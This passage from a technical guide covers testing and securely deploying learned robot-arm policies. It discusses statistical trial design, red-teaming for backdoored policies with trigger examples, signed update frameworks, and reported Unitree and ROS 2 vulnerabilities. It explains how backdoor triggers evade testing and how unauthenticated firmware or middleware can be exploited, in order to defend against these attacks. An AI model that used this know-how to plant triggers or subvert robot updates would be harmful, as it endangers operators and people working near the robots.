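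The test scenes also need to be checked for false successes. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), five of 200 simulated scenes registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5 percent. The experimenters excluded those scenes and watched the recording of every claimed success. The fleet's integrator can find such scenes by running a policy that never moves the robot.

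The integrator should test the new version in simulation first, because this can eliminate a bad candidate without hardware trials. In the hardware trials, the new and deployed versions should run in random order. If all the trials of the new version took place in the afternoon, the effect of a change in the light could be mistaken for a difference between the versions. The person who scores the trials should not know which version is running.

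Finally, the integrator records the decision, who made it, the individual results, and the digests of the checkpoint and test set. The record should include rejected candidates. If ten checkpoints each fail dangerously in 1 percent of tasks, the chance that at least one completes 300 trials without such a failure is about 40 percent. That checkpoint's results would look convincing to a reviewer who didn't see the results of the other nine.

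### How many trials a claim needs

If a policy's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If no dangerous failure occurs, 300 trials support a claim that the rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 support a limit of 0.1 percent. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the fleet would still have 60 dangerous failures a day.

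If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so supporting the 1 percent claim takes 473 trials. The integrator cannot plan for 300 trials and extend to 473 only if one fails, because a policy with a true failure rate of 1 percent would then pass about 7.5 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

Comparing two versions usually takes more trials than people expect. If their true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of trials needed for each version is about

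n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, the chance of reporting a difference between two equally good versions. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, the chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 95 and 93 percent, the formula gives about 2,200 trials per version. A difference that small would still cause 1,200 more failed tasks a day across the fleet.

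Robotics studies seldom run that many trials. The usual number is 20 to 30, according to *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026). *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports 25 successes in 30 trials of a gear-assembly task, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 66.4 to 92.7 percent.

With so few trials, "no significant difference" is a dangerous pass criterion, because a small test will rarely detect a difference even when there is one. In one of the comparisons by Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, two open VLAs succeeded in 68 and 76 of 100 trials, and none of the statistical tests found a significant difference. The integrator should instead require evidence that the new version is no more than, say, 2 percentage points worse than the deployed one. If both versions truly succeed 95 percent of the time, a test with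 a 5 percent chance of passing a version exactly 2 points worse needs about 1,470 trials of each.

| Claim | Trials | Time on one arm at 300 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures below 1%, none seen | 300 | 1 day |
| Dangerous failures below 0.1%, none seen | 3,000 | 10 days |
| Dangerous failures below 0.01%, none seen | 30,000 | 100 days |
| New version no more than 2 points worse | 1,470 of each version | 10 days |
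| 95% success distinguished from 93% | 2,200 of each version | 15 days |

The times are for an arm working at its production pace. Testing would take longer if a person had to reset the scene after each attempt.

### Stopping early

An integrator that checks the results after every trial and stops as soon as they look significant will report false differences too often. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues confirmed this for Barnard's test, a standard method for a fixed number of trials. Their method, STEP, is a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checking.

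Before the trials begin, the integrator chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable error rate. STEP then calculates whether to stop or continue for every possible count of successes at every stage, allotting an equal share of the acceptable error rate to each stage. In the towel comparison, it would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials of each checkpoint, depending on the chosen maximum, instead of 50. Across the experiments, it needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

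N-SCORE, which Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced, also accepts partial credit, such as half a point for grasping the part but failing to place it. It keeps a running total of evidence X, which starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

X_after = X_before × [1 + ξ(r_new − r_old)]

Here r is each version's score from 0 to 1, and ξ is a number from 0 to 1, set before the pair's results are known. If X reaches 20, the integrator stops testing and concludes that the new version is better. If the new version isn't better, X does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, a pair in which only the new version succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, so eight such pairs in a row would be enough to reach 20.

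In a reanalysis of existing results for two policies on five real tasks, STEP needed 376 trials using only success or failure, and N-SCORE needed 286 using partial credit, compared with 500 for a fixed plan. With partial credit, a version that grasps more parts but places fewer could earn the higher average, so the integrator should check completed tasks separately before deciding on release.

Sequential tests save the most trials when the versions differ greatly. Adding the tolerated 2 points to each difference in N-SCORE's formula turns it into a test of whether the new version is at most 2 points worse. But if both versions succeed 95 percent of the time, X would grow so slowly that the test would take well over 1,000 trials of each version on average.

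When there are several candidates, *AnyRank* first runs trials on the comparisons it can settle soonest, then reassigns their share of the permitted error to the harder ones. It needed up to 50 percent fewer hardware trials than other statistically rigorous methods. It can also use simulation results to decide where to start. If the simulated ranking is wrong, the integrator may waste some trials, but the limit on the chance of a wrong final ranking still holds.

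### Borrowing evidence from simulation

Simulated rollouts are cheap, but a simulator may make the task easier or harder than it is in reality. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by running some scenes both in simulation and on a real arm. One version of their method, SureSim, estimates the real success rate as

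average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired scenes

Suppose a policy succeeds in 97 percent of 5,000 simulated rollouts. In another 100 scenes, it succeeds 96 times in simulation and 90 times on the real arm. The simulator overstates success by 6 percentage points in those scenes, so the estimated success rate on the real arm is 97 − 6 = 91 percent. More simulation makes the 97 percent figure more precise, but the 6-point correction still depends on the 100 real trials.

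The saving therefore depends on how well the simulator predicts individual outcomes. The experiments used a real Franka arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. SureSim saved over 25 percent of the hardware trials for a policy whose real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and over 20 percent for a fine-tuned π0 policy with a correlation of 0.59. Without the hardest of the four starting positions, π0's correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared.

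A simulator that ranks policies well can still be of little use for comparing two successive releases. *RoboWorld* (2026), which uses a learned video model as its simulator, reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard, but across only eight policies. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations, but claims only that policies that do substantially better in simulation are likely to do better in reality. Neither result shows that a simulator could detect a 2-point loss. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns against judging a simulator by how realistic it looks and calls for paired measurements.

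### Conditions that the bound covers

A bound of 1 percent applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues tested one policy on cleaning up a spill, first with a white towel and a short blue mug, as in its training data. The policy succeeded in 80 percent of those trials but in only 28 percent with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug, a drop that more trials with the original objects would not have revealed.

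The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the integrator runs ten trials with each of 30 objects, and outcomes for the same object have a correlation of 0.2. The 300 trials then contain about as much information as 107 independent ones, so the bound is about 2.8 percent instead of 1 percent. For a claim about objects in general, the number of different objects matters more than the number of trials. In one SureSim experiment, the team averaged five trials per object and treated each object as a single observation.

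A backdoor is the extreme case of an untested condition, since it causes no failures in testing if its trigger never appears. If a trigger turns up by chance in one task in 100,000, a campaign of 3,000 trials would have about a 3 percent chance of including it, while the fleet would encounter it about every 40 hours. If the attacker chose an object that is absent from the site until someone brings it in, even a very long campaign under ordinary conditions would record no failures from the backdoor.

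### Red-team trials

In red-team trials, testers try to make the policy misbehave by putting unfamiliar objects on the table, rewording instructions, starting the arm in odd poses and changing the lighting. They can start with the objects and phrases in the contractor's recordings. They should also introduce each object at different moments, because Kalra and colleagues found that a trigger did far more harm at critical moments than at random ones.

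Testers need to record what the arm did, not only whether it crashed or dropped something. Li and colleagues trained one backdoored policy to put a piece of fried chicken on a plate when it saw a blue cube and received a particular phrase. The movement is harmless in itself and resembles the arm's normal job of putting a cup on the plate, so a tester looking only for violent motion would miss it.

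That backdoor needs both the cube and the phrase, so testing objects and phrases separately would not reveal it. Suppose the testers list 200 objects, 50 phrases, 20 starting poses and 5 kinds of lighting. One arm would need more than nine years to test all one million combinations. Trying every object with every phrase takes 10,000 trials, or 33 days. By varying the pose and lighting systematically in the same trials, the testers can also cover every other pair of conditions. If the policy normally fails 5 percent of its tasks, they would have about 500 failed trials to repeat.

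This schedule would catch a trigger that combines three conditions only by luck, and it would miss any trigger that isn't on the lists, such as a particular scratch on a mug or a phrase in another language. A clean result therefore doesn't prove that the model has no backdoor, and neither does a clean result from a backdoor scanner.

### Faults without an attacker

Fine-tuning a policy can erase skills because it doesn't protect performance on tasks missing from the new demonstrations. Suppose the integrator retrains the fleet's policy for one task, and success on another falls from 95 to 69 percent. The average across all 13 tasks would fall by only 2 points, and detecting that drop would take about 2,200 trials of each version. If the integrator tested each task separately, about 55 trials per task, or roughly 700 for each version, would be enough to detect the loss. The per-task figure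 allows for a stricter significance level, because 13 separate tests at 5 percent would give at least one false alarm about half the time. Mixing old demonstrations into the new training set can reduce forgetting, but the integrator still has to test for it.

A new camera or calibration can cause failures even when the weights stay the same. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, explains that a policy may learn to compensate for a constant misalignment during training and then fail on a robot with a different one. If a camera 80 centimetres from the table turns by 1 degree, its view of the table shifts by about 1.4 centimetres, which could make the arm miss a small part. The fleet's 200 arms will not all be aligned identically, so the integrator should spread the hardware trials over several of them.

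The software that turns the policy's outputs into movement can also misread them. *Physical AI* gives the example of a gripper at 0.10 metres that should move to 0.12. One policy might output the target, 0.12, and another the change, 0.02. If the controller treated 0.02 as the target, the gripper would move 8 centimetres in the wrong direction. Before the full trials, the integrator should command a few small known movements at low speed and measure the results.

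Quantisation slightly changes many weights, which changes some of the robot's actions. In a model such as OpenVLA, which picks the highest-scoring of 256 bins for each number in an action, a small change in the scores can change which bin it picks. This usually shifts the arm by a fraction of a millimetre, but near the moment of grasping it could change whether the gripper closes. Quantising or compiling can also alter how quickly the policy produces actions, and *Physical AI* warns that a timing mismatch between training and execution can change the motion. The final trials should therefore use the compiled file on the robot's own processor, because results for the original 14-gigabyte checkpoint don't cover these changes.

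### Controllers that keep learning

Some robots update their weights or add skills while they work, so after the first change they are no longer running the approved version. If each arm in the fleet learned separately and changed its weights every night, testing every new version with 300 trials would take 60,000 trials a day, which is the fleet's entire output.

*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes approving the robot's permissions instead of its weights. A signed contract specifies what the robot is for, what it may not do, which bodies it may control and who may update it. A gate outside the learned model compares the effect of each proposed action with the contract. The robot may learn freely within these limits, and the system logs each change, but the operator must sign any change that would widen the limits. For example, the robot could learn on its own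 to grip lower because a glass shelf flexes, but it could not turn that lesson into a rule to override its grip limits whenever it is uncertain.

The contract restricts what the robot may do but does not ensure that it works well. An arm could start dropping twice as many parts without exceeding any permission. The protection also depends on the gate correctly identifying the effects of actions, which Qin and colleagues describe as an open problem for robots. They tested their method of tracing effects only in a software testbed, and they disclose that they built the system used as their main example.

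Factory arms can use a simpler arrangement that separates learning from operation. The arms collect experience while running fixed weights, and the integrator periodically vets the recordings, trains one new version and tests it. To avoid negotiating every release, the operator and integrator can agree on a plan in advance. The plan might allow changes only to an adapter, for the existing 13 tasks and on the same equipment. It might also specify the tests, the pass criteria and when to return to the previous version. Any change outside the plan would need separate approval.

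The plan should compare every new version with the version the operator originally approved. If each release only had to come within 2 percentage points of the previous one's success rate, ten releases could lower the rate by 20 points without any of them failing a test.

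## Delivering firmware and model updates to robots

Once a new version has passed its tests, the integrator has to install exactly that version on 200 arms, and each arm has to reject anything else. Feng and colleagues place over-the-air updates (software, firmware or weights that a robot receives through a network) in the layer that connects a fleet to shared models. An attacker who takes over the update channel could therefore change every arm at once. Signing the files is necessary, but an attacker who can't forge an update may still be able to send an old one, combine parts of two updates, or withhold a fix.

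### From the build server to the moving arm

At the factory, the robot maker stores the digest of a public key in each arm's processor, where nobody can rewrite it, along with a small permanent program that uses it. Together they form the hardware root of trust, which every later check relies on. In secure boot, the permanent program verifies the signature on the bootloader, which starts the operating system, each time the arm powers on. The bootloader then verifies the operating system, and the arm does not start if either check fails.

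An update then goes through eight steps:

1. The build server produces the new files. A signing service on a separate machine signs a manifest that lists their digests, the version number and the equipment they fit.
2. The arm downloads the manifest and verifies its signature.
3. The arm checks that the version isn't too old and that the update fits its hardware and its other software.
4. While it keeps working, the arm downloads the files to a spare partition, a section of storage not in use, and compares their digests with the manifest.
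5. The arm finishes its task, puts down the part, moves to a parking position and locks its brakes. It then restarts from the spare partition.
6. The bootloader verifies the new software and starts it on trial, with the motors still switched off.
7. The new software runs a health check.
8. If the check succeeds, the arm commits to the new version. If it fails, the bootloader reverts to the old partition, which is still intact.

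The signing service should require a test report for the exact digests it is asked to sign. Otherwise it would sign whatever an intruder on the build server sent it.

Uptane, a standard for updating vehicle software, gives a parked vehicle as an example of safe conditions for installing an update. A robot arm needs the same care, because it could drop a part if it restarts mid-lift. A separate safety controller, which the update does not change, should control when power returns to the motors.

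A useful health check tests the policy as well as the computer. The arm could run the new policy on 100 recorded observations and compare the actions with those the integrator obtained from the same policy file on the same type of processor. This would expose a wrong action table or a damaged file before the arm moves. The arm could then make a few slow, predefined movements to check the cameras and joints. The bootloader should count failed starts and revert to the previous version after, for example, three, because a version that crashes immediately cannot report its own failure.

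### Measured boot and remote attestation

Secure boot stops unapproved software from starting, but it gives the operator no evidence of what is running on arm 137. Measured boot creates that evidence. Before each program starts the next one, it hashes it and sends the digest to a security chip, often a trusted platform module (TPM). No program can write a chosen value into the chip's register. It can only extend the register:

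R_after = H(R_before ‖ digest of the next program)

The final value depends on every program in the sequence and their order. If an unapproved program has run, later programs can't restore the approved value, because they would have to find an input that hashes to it.

In remote attestation, the operator's server sends the arm a new random number. The chip signs that number and the register's value with a key that never leaves the chip. The server verifies the signature and checks that the signed number is the one it sent, which rules out replaying an earlier response. It then compares the register's value with a list of approved values.

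The operator has to keep that list of correct values up to date. With three hardware revisions and four firmware versions in use, the fleet would already have 12 correct values, and an operator who falls behind will see false alarms and may start to ignore them. The measurements are also taken at start-up, so the arm still passes attestation if an attacker takes over a program later.

Uptane requires a simpler kind of evidence, a signed report from each control unit in the vehicle listing the digests of the installed software, the time, any sign of an attack, and a number that changes with every update cycle. An operator can use these reports to find arms that missed an update. But the unit's own software writes the report, so an attacker who controls that software and can use its key can write a false one. A security chip makes this harder because the running software cannot reset the register.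 The standard describes Uptane as designed to work well alongside TPMs and other protections.

### Forged, old, mixed and withheld updates

Work on The Update Framework (TUF) began in 2009, after two researchers found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF's specification divides signing among four roles with separate keys.

| Role | What it signs | Attack it blocks |
|---|---|---|
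| Root | The list of keys to trust for every role | Updates signed with a withdrawn key |
| Targets | The digest and size of each file | Forged files and endless downloads |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all the targets lists | Mixtures of lists that never belonged together |
| Timestamp | The digest and version of the newest snapshot | Withheld updates |

A robot arm checks for updates by first downloading the small timestamp file. If that file lists a newer snapshot, the arm downloads the snapshot, then the targets list and finally the update, checking each file against the one before it. Every signed list has a version number, and the arm rejects any list older than the one it already has, which blocks old updates.

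The lists also have expiry dates. Suppose the integrator's server signs a new timestamp every hour and each one expires after a day. An attacker on the network could answer the arm's requests with an old timestamp, but only until it expired. The arm would then raise an alarm, but it would still lack the update. Someone who controls the network can always block a download, and TUF guarantees only that the arm will detect this.

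Expiry also protects an arm that has spent six months in storage. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) includes an offline device with old firmware in its list of threats. An attacker could offer the stored arm a three-month-old version with a known flaw, and the arm's version check would accept it because it is newer than the installed one. An expired list would reveal the attack, provided the arm knows the date. Uptane therefore requires a secure source of time, since an attacker who can set the clock back can make expired lists look current.

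Each role can have several keys and require a minimum number of signatures, called a threshold. To replace the root role's keys, holders of the old and new keys both sign a new key list. If the old list had a threshold of two and the new one has a threshold of three, the new list needs at least two signatures from the old keys and three from the new. A robot arm that missed several changes downloads each list it missed and checks them in order, so it can verify the latest list starting from the keys installed at the factory.

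The targets role can also delegate part of its authority. It could allow the fleet's robot maker to sign only firmware and the integrator to sign only policies. A thief who stole the robot maker's delegated key could not then use it to release a new policy. Uptane also allows a requirement that several parties sign the same information about a file. The operator could use this to ensure that no policy reaches the arms unless the operator has signed it.

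### Two repositories for one fleet

TUF works well when every client should receive the same files, but a fleet often needs different files for different machines. The Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) explains that earlier systems forced a choice between online and offline keys. A server with an online key, which it can use automatically at any time, could choose updates for each vehicle on demand, but so could an attacker who broke into the server. Offline keys were safer but too slow for choosing each vehicle's updates on demand.

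Uptane uses two repositories. The Image repository contains all available software, and its most important keys stay offline. The Director repository uses online keys to sign instructions about which software each vehicle should install. A unit that performs full verification installs a file only if both repositories list it with matching details.

Uptane covers ground vehicles and, according to the standard, could also apply to medical devices and autonomous aircraft. Its mechanism does not depend on the type of machine, so it should suit robot arms. In the fleet, each arm's main computer would perform full verification and pass files on to the small controllers in the joints.

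An attacker who took over only the Director could not make an arm's main computer install forged software, but could choose which genuine files to send. They might send a new policy to all 200 arms on the first day, bypassing any staged release, or send it without the firmware it needs. Uptane narrows the attacker's choice by checking that a file suits the unit's hardware and that its release number has not gone down.

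Controllers with little computing power may perform only partial verification, in which they check just the Director's list of files and rely on the main computer to compare the two repositories. An attacker who controlled both the Director and the main computer could therefore install anything on these controllers, and Uptane's threat model does not rule this out. Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* adds that a controller with partial verification has "no truly secure way to invalidate a signing key". If a key were stolen, the integrator might have to send these controllers a new software image containing new keys.

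The Uptane standard excludes physical tampering, malware inside a trusted package, and break-ins at the build system from its scope. A checkpoint trained on poisoned demonstrations counts as malware inside a trusted package, so Uptane would deliver it like any other update.

### Manifests for small devices

A controller inside a robot joint may have too little memory for several signed lists. The IETF's Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) working group is developing a compact manifest for such devices. Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues describe the format in a June 2026 draft, *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format*.

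A SUIT manifest contains short commands as well as digests and a sequence number. Some commands test a condition, such as whether the device is the right model, and others perform an action, such as copying a file to the spare partition. The same few commands, in a different order, can describe updates for very different devices. To install an update, the device verifies the manifest's signature, checks that the manifest applies to it, fetches the files, installs them and verifies the result. At start-up it verifies the software again, loads it and runs it. For secure boot, the bootloader must also verify the manifest's signature again and check again that the manifest applies to the device.

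Verifying a signature every time a small device starts takes time and energy. The draft therefore lets the bootloader verify the signature once and attach a message authentication code, a short tag computed with a secret key. At later starts, the bootloader only needs to check the tag. This is safe only if the bootloader can protect the key, because anyone who obtained it could produce valid tags for other software.

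Because the firmware's author signs the manifest, the files can be stored on an untrusted server. According to Moran and colleagues, an attacker who broke into such a server could only prevent updates. A sequence number shows which of two manifests is newer, but not whether an even newer one exists. In the fleet, the arm's main computer could use TUF's timestamps to check for a newer manifest, then pass the SUIT manifest to the joint.

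### Encryption without authentication

Encryption hides a file's contents, and authentication shows who made it. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree relied on encryption to authenticate its robots' firmware, which left the robots with a security flaw. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a report by Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), which discovered the flaw, describes Unitree's firmware packages. Each contains encrypted firmware and an MD5 digest. The robot calculates the decryption key from a number in the package and constants built into its update program.

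The encryption is symmetric, so anyone who has extracted the constants from one update program can decrypt a genuine package, alter the firmware and encrypt it again with the same key. The MD5 digest is unsigned, so the attacker can replace it too. The robot accepts the package because nothing in it depends on a secret that only Unitree knows.

AHA! suggests a digital signature, which would solve this. The robot would hold only the public key, so an attacker who copied everything on the robot still couldn't sign a package. The manufacturer could keep encrypting packages to protect trade secrets. Uptane's *Best Practices* treat encryption as a separate decision from how a unit verifies its updates.

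AHA! reports that an altered package could replace the robot's entire operating system or install a backdoor that survives later updates. It rates the flaw's severity 7.8 out of 10, assuming the attacker needs local access and some action by a user. *CVE-2026-1442 Detail* (2026), the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), says the flaw appears to affect all of Unitree's products as of 26 February 2026. It adds that there was no publicly documented way to insert an altered package without the owner's knowledge. The entry repeats the discoverers' description without assessing severity itself, so it does not independently confirm their findings. AHA! published without notifying Unitree, citing the company's past hostility to people who report flaws, and neither record includes a response from Unitree.

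*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports ten flaws in the Bluetooth set-up, phone app, cloud service and hardware of Unitree's four-legged Go2. One is in how the app confirms that it has reached the right server. The app should check that a trusted authority issued the server's certificate and that the certificate names the intended server. Instead, it accepted any certificate for any server, so an attacker who could intercept the phone's traffic could pose as Unitree's cloud service and read or change login tokens and connection settings.

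The team does not report using this flaw to deliver firmware, but the flaw shows why an update's security should not depend on the connection. TUF is designed to remain secure without an encrypted connection, since its signatures protect the files whatever route they take.

A second flaw let anyone who could plug in a USB cable bypass the update system. The Go2's main processor has a maintenance mode that let the team read every partition and also allowed writing to them, with no password and no secure boot. An attacker could use this mode to install altered system software, and the owner would have no reliable way to detect it. The robot also accepted remote logins over the local network, with the same trivial password on every unit. Huang and colleagues say this would let an intruder replace the firmware without touching the robot.

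They recommend secure boot, authentication for anyone who writes firmware, restricted maintenance ports, and a block on installing older firmware versions. They argue that other robots share these structural problems, but they tested only this model. The fleet's operator should ask the robot maker for evidence on each point and test the maintenance port on one of its own arms.

### Stolen signing keys

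A signature check cannot distinguish the owner of a key from a thief, so the damage depends on what the key can sign.

| Stolen key | What the thief could do | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp key | Hide new versions until the current snapshot expires | The root role names a new key |
| Director's online keys | Choose which genuine files each arm installs | The root role names new keys, and the operator checks every arm's version |
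| Enough targets keys for one repository | Approve forged files there, but arms with full verification also need the other repository's approval | The root role names new keys, and the integrator reviews recent signatures |
| Enough root keys | Replace the keys for every other role | Someone installs new root keys on each arm by another route |

For the last row, TUF's specification states that if thieves obtain enough root keys to reach the threshold, it is safest to assume that they have already installed malware, and that recovery is nearly impossible. Even if restoring one arm took only 20 minutes, restoring the fleet would take about 67 hours of work.

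Thresholds make such a theft less likely. Suppose each key has a 5 percent chance of theft in a year. A role with one key has the same 5 percent risk. If a role has five keys and requires three signatures, the chance that thieves get at least three is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12 percent. This holds only if the thefts are independent, and five keys in the same safe offer little more protection than one. The threshold also allows for accidents, as the role can lose two of the five keys and still sign.

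A thief with a key that cannot approve files can still do lasting harm by signing lists with extremely high version numbers. The arms would then reject every later genuine list as old. This is known in TUF as a fast-forward attack. When the root role replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys, each client deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot lists, so it can accept lower version numbers again.

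The secure boot key is the hardest to replace because its digest is permanently stored in the processor. Some processors can store several key digests and disable one of them. If the processors in the fleet's arms can store only one, theft of the key could mean replacing 200 circuit boards, so the operator should ask about this before buying.

A hardware security module signs files without revealing its private key, so an intruder can't copy the key. But an intruder with access to the module can still use it to sign files. The integrator should therefore compare the module's count of signatures with the entries in its transparency log.

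### Weights outside the verified image

Integrators usually want to change the policy more often than the operating system, so they may store its checkpoint on an ordinary data partition. Secure boot then verifies the operating system and the program that loads the policy, but not the policy itself. An attacker with write access to that partition could replace the checkpoint, and the robot would still start normally and pass remote attestation.

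To close this gap, the loading program, which secure boot has already verified, should verify the checkpoint's signed manifest before loading any weights. It should also send the checkpoint's digest to the security chip. The register's value would then depend on the policy too, so attestation would reveal a substituted policy. The same checks should cover the action table, adapters and calibration files.

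The check can still fail if the program reads the checkpoint file once to compute the digest and again to load the weights. An attacker who replaces the file between the two reads can get an unapproved policy loaded. The simplest remedy is to read the file into memory once, hash that copy and load the weights from it.

Alternatively, the operating system can verify the file in pieces. A Linux feature called dm-verity keeps a tree of digests for a partition and checks each block when reading it from storage. The fleet's 3.5-gigabyte compiled model fills about 850,000 blocks of 4 kilobytes each, and their digests take up 27 megabytes. The partition must be read-only, so the arm would install a new policy by writing it to a spare partition, as it does with the operating system.

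Neither method covers changes to the weights after loading. Radiation or a failing chip can flip a bit in memory, and an attacker who controls another program on the same computer may be able to change weights. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.01 into about 3.4 × 10³⁶. In a quantised model, a flipped bit in a block's scale changes every weight in the block.

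Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits but does not stop a program from writing false values. The arm can also hash the weights in memory at regular intervals. If the loading program has rearranged the weights, the arm can't compare this hash with the manifest and needs a reference digest computed immediately after loading. With an hourly check, an arm could do 12 or 13 tasks with altered weights before the change was detected. An attacker who controls the operating system could also falsify the check. Restarting the arm every day reloads the weights from a verified file, which limits how long a change in memory can last.

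### Blocking old versions and going back

An arm should reject old versions, because they may have known flaws that an attacker could exploit by reinstalling them. But the operator also needs to go back to an old version when a new one works badly. Suppose the fleet has run version 41 for months and starts dropping parts after an update to version 42. The operator wants to reinstall version 41, but the arms cannot distinguish that request from an attack.

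The arm keeps version 41 on its other partition and does not raise its minimum version until it has committed to version 42. If a problem appears during the health check, it can therefore revert by itself, even without a network connection. The SUIT draft permits this because, although a device must choose the newest valid manifest, its policy may allow the next newest if that version fails.

An attacker could exploit that permission to force the arm back to version 41 by making version 42 fail, for example by cutting the power during each health check. This would restore any security flaw that version 42 repaired. The operator should therefore treat repeated reversions as a possible attack, and raise the minimum version to 42 once that version has proved reliable.

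If a problem appears after the arm has committed an update, the integrator can sign the old version 41 files again as version 43, and the arms accept them as an ordinary update. TUF allows this because its version numbers belong to the signed lists, so a new list can name an old file. Uptane's release numbers likewise belong to the information about a file. The files' digests have not changed, so the earlier test results still apply if the rest of the arm's software is also the same. An attacker cannot do this without the signing keys.

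Firmware and policy weights need separate minimum versions, because a flaw in old firmware is no reason to ban an old policy. The integrator should also list the combinations it has tested, since a given policy may never have run with the latest firmware. A minimum version blocks every earlier release, so if version 38 of a policy turns out to contain a backdoor, a minimum of 39 would also block version 37, which may be sound. A signed list of banned digests would block only the bad file.

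Reverting can also fail if version 42 converted the arm's calibration file to a format that version 41 cannot read. The arm should save a copy of such files before every update, and the integrator should practise reverting on a test arm before each release.

### Releasing to a few arms first

In a staged rollout, the operator installs a new version on a few arms and waits before updating the rest. Ten arms do 3,000 tasks a day. If the new version has a fault that occurs once per 1,000 tasks on average, the chance that it appears within a day is

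1 − (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The ten arms would have about three such faults that day, a twentieth as many as the full fleet. For a fault that occurs once per 10,000 tasks, the chance of seeing at least one that day falls to 26 percent. Raising it to 95 percent would take ten days with ten arms, or less time if more arms were added in stages.

| Stage | Arms | Time | Tasks so far | Fault rate that would appear with 95% probability |
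|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 day | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 2 days | 33,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 3 | 200 | 1 day | 93,000 | 1 in 31,000 |

These figures assume that someone recognises the fault when it happens. That is likely if the arm hits a fixture, but less likely if the new version only makes a common failure slightly more common. If the old version fails 5 percent of its tasks, ten arms have about 150 failures a day, and chance alone can move that number by about 23 either way. A rise to 5.5 percent would add only 15 failures and would probably go unnoticed on the first day. The operator should set stopping limits in advance and leave the other arms on the old version for comparison.

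An urgent security fix needs a faster schedule, because at least 150 arms would still have the flaw during the three days before the last stage. The operator could shorten each stage to a few hours and accept a greater risk of missing an ordinary fault. The operator should also check the arms' version reports before each new stage, since an arm that never received the update would look the same as one that was updated without trouble.

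The choice of arms matters as much as their number. Updating ten neighbouring arms that do the same task would not test the update on the other 12 tasks. The first group should cover as many tasks, cameras and hardware revisions as possible.

A backdoor will not activate if its trigger is absent from those ten workstations. If the trigger is an object found at 20 of the 200 workstations, ten arms chosen at random would all miss it about 34 percent of the time, and even an arm that encountered it might do nothing that anyone noticed. An attacker who controls when the trigger appears can wait until the new version is running on all 200 arms.

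## Segmenting and authenticating the robot's middleware

A robot arm with verified firmware and a verified policy can still receive a false motion command from another program. Checking files doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can send the command without changing any of them. To control which programs can send which messages, the integrator has to segment the middleware and authenticate the programs that use it.

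### Nodes, topics and discovery

A ROS 2 application consists of nodes, each doing one job, such as reading the camera. Nodes communicate mainly through topics, and any number of nodes can publish or subscribe to the same topic. A node calls a service when it needs a single reply to a request. ROS 2 builds each service from two DDS topics, one for requests and one for replies, so rules about topics also apply to services.

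Nodes find each other through discovery. In DDS, a participant represents one node or several nodes that share a process. Each new participant announces itself to the local network and exchanges lists of topics with the participants already there. If one publishes a topic that another subscribes to, and their data types and delivery settings are compatible, they connect directly.

A default installation doesn't check who joins the robot's network. Goerke, Timmermann and Baumgart conclude in *Who Controls Your Robot?* that neither the original ROS nor ROS 2 protects against attackers on the network by default. Someone who plugged a laptop into the arm's network could start a node and publish motion commands, and the motion controller would accept them. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* that messages carry no information about their publisher,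 so the controller couldn't tell the intruder's commands from the policy's. If the policy sent 25 commands a second and the intruder sent 250, ten of every eleven commands would come from the intruder.

According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, some firmware versions of Unitree's four-legged Go2 robot did not authenticate participants on one DDS topic. An attacker on the same network could send the robot a program, which ran with full privileges once someone pressed a particular button on the robot's controller. The program remained after a restart. The fault was in the product, since DDS has a security extension that would have authenticated the sender.

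### From message flows to zones

Securing the middleware takes seven steps:

1. Map every message flow, including services and connections outside ROS 2.
2. Group the components into zones.
3. Restrict the links between zones.
4. Give each component its own identity.
5. Write permissions that allow only the messages each component needs.
6. Turn on authentication and encryption, and make them compulsory.
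7. Test the result with an unauthorised node.

The integrator should draw the map from a running arm as well as from the design documents, because nodes often have interfaces their designers have forgotten. For example, ROS 2 nodes normally have services that let other nodes change their settings. If the motion controller keeps its speed limit as a setting, anyone who can call the service can raise the limit. The map should also include the maintenance ports, USB sockets and radios, which ROS 2 tools don't list.

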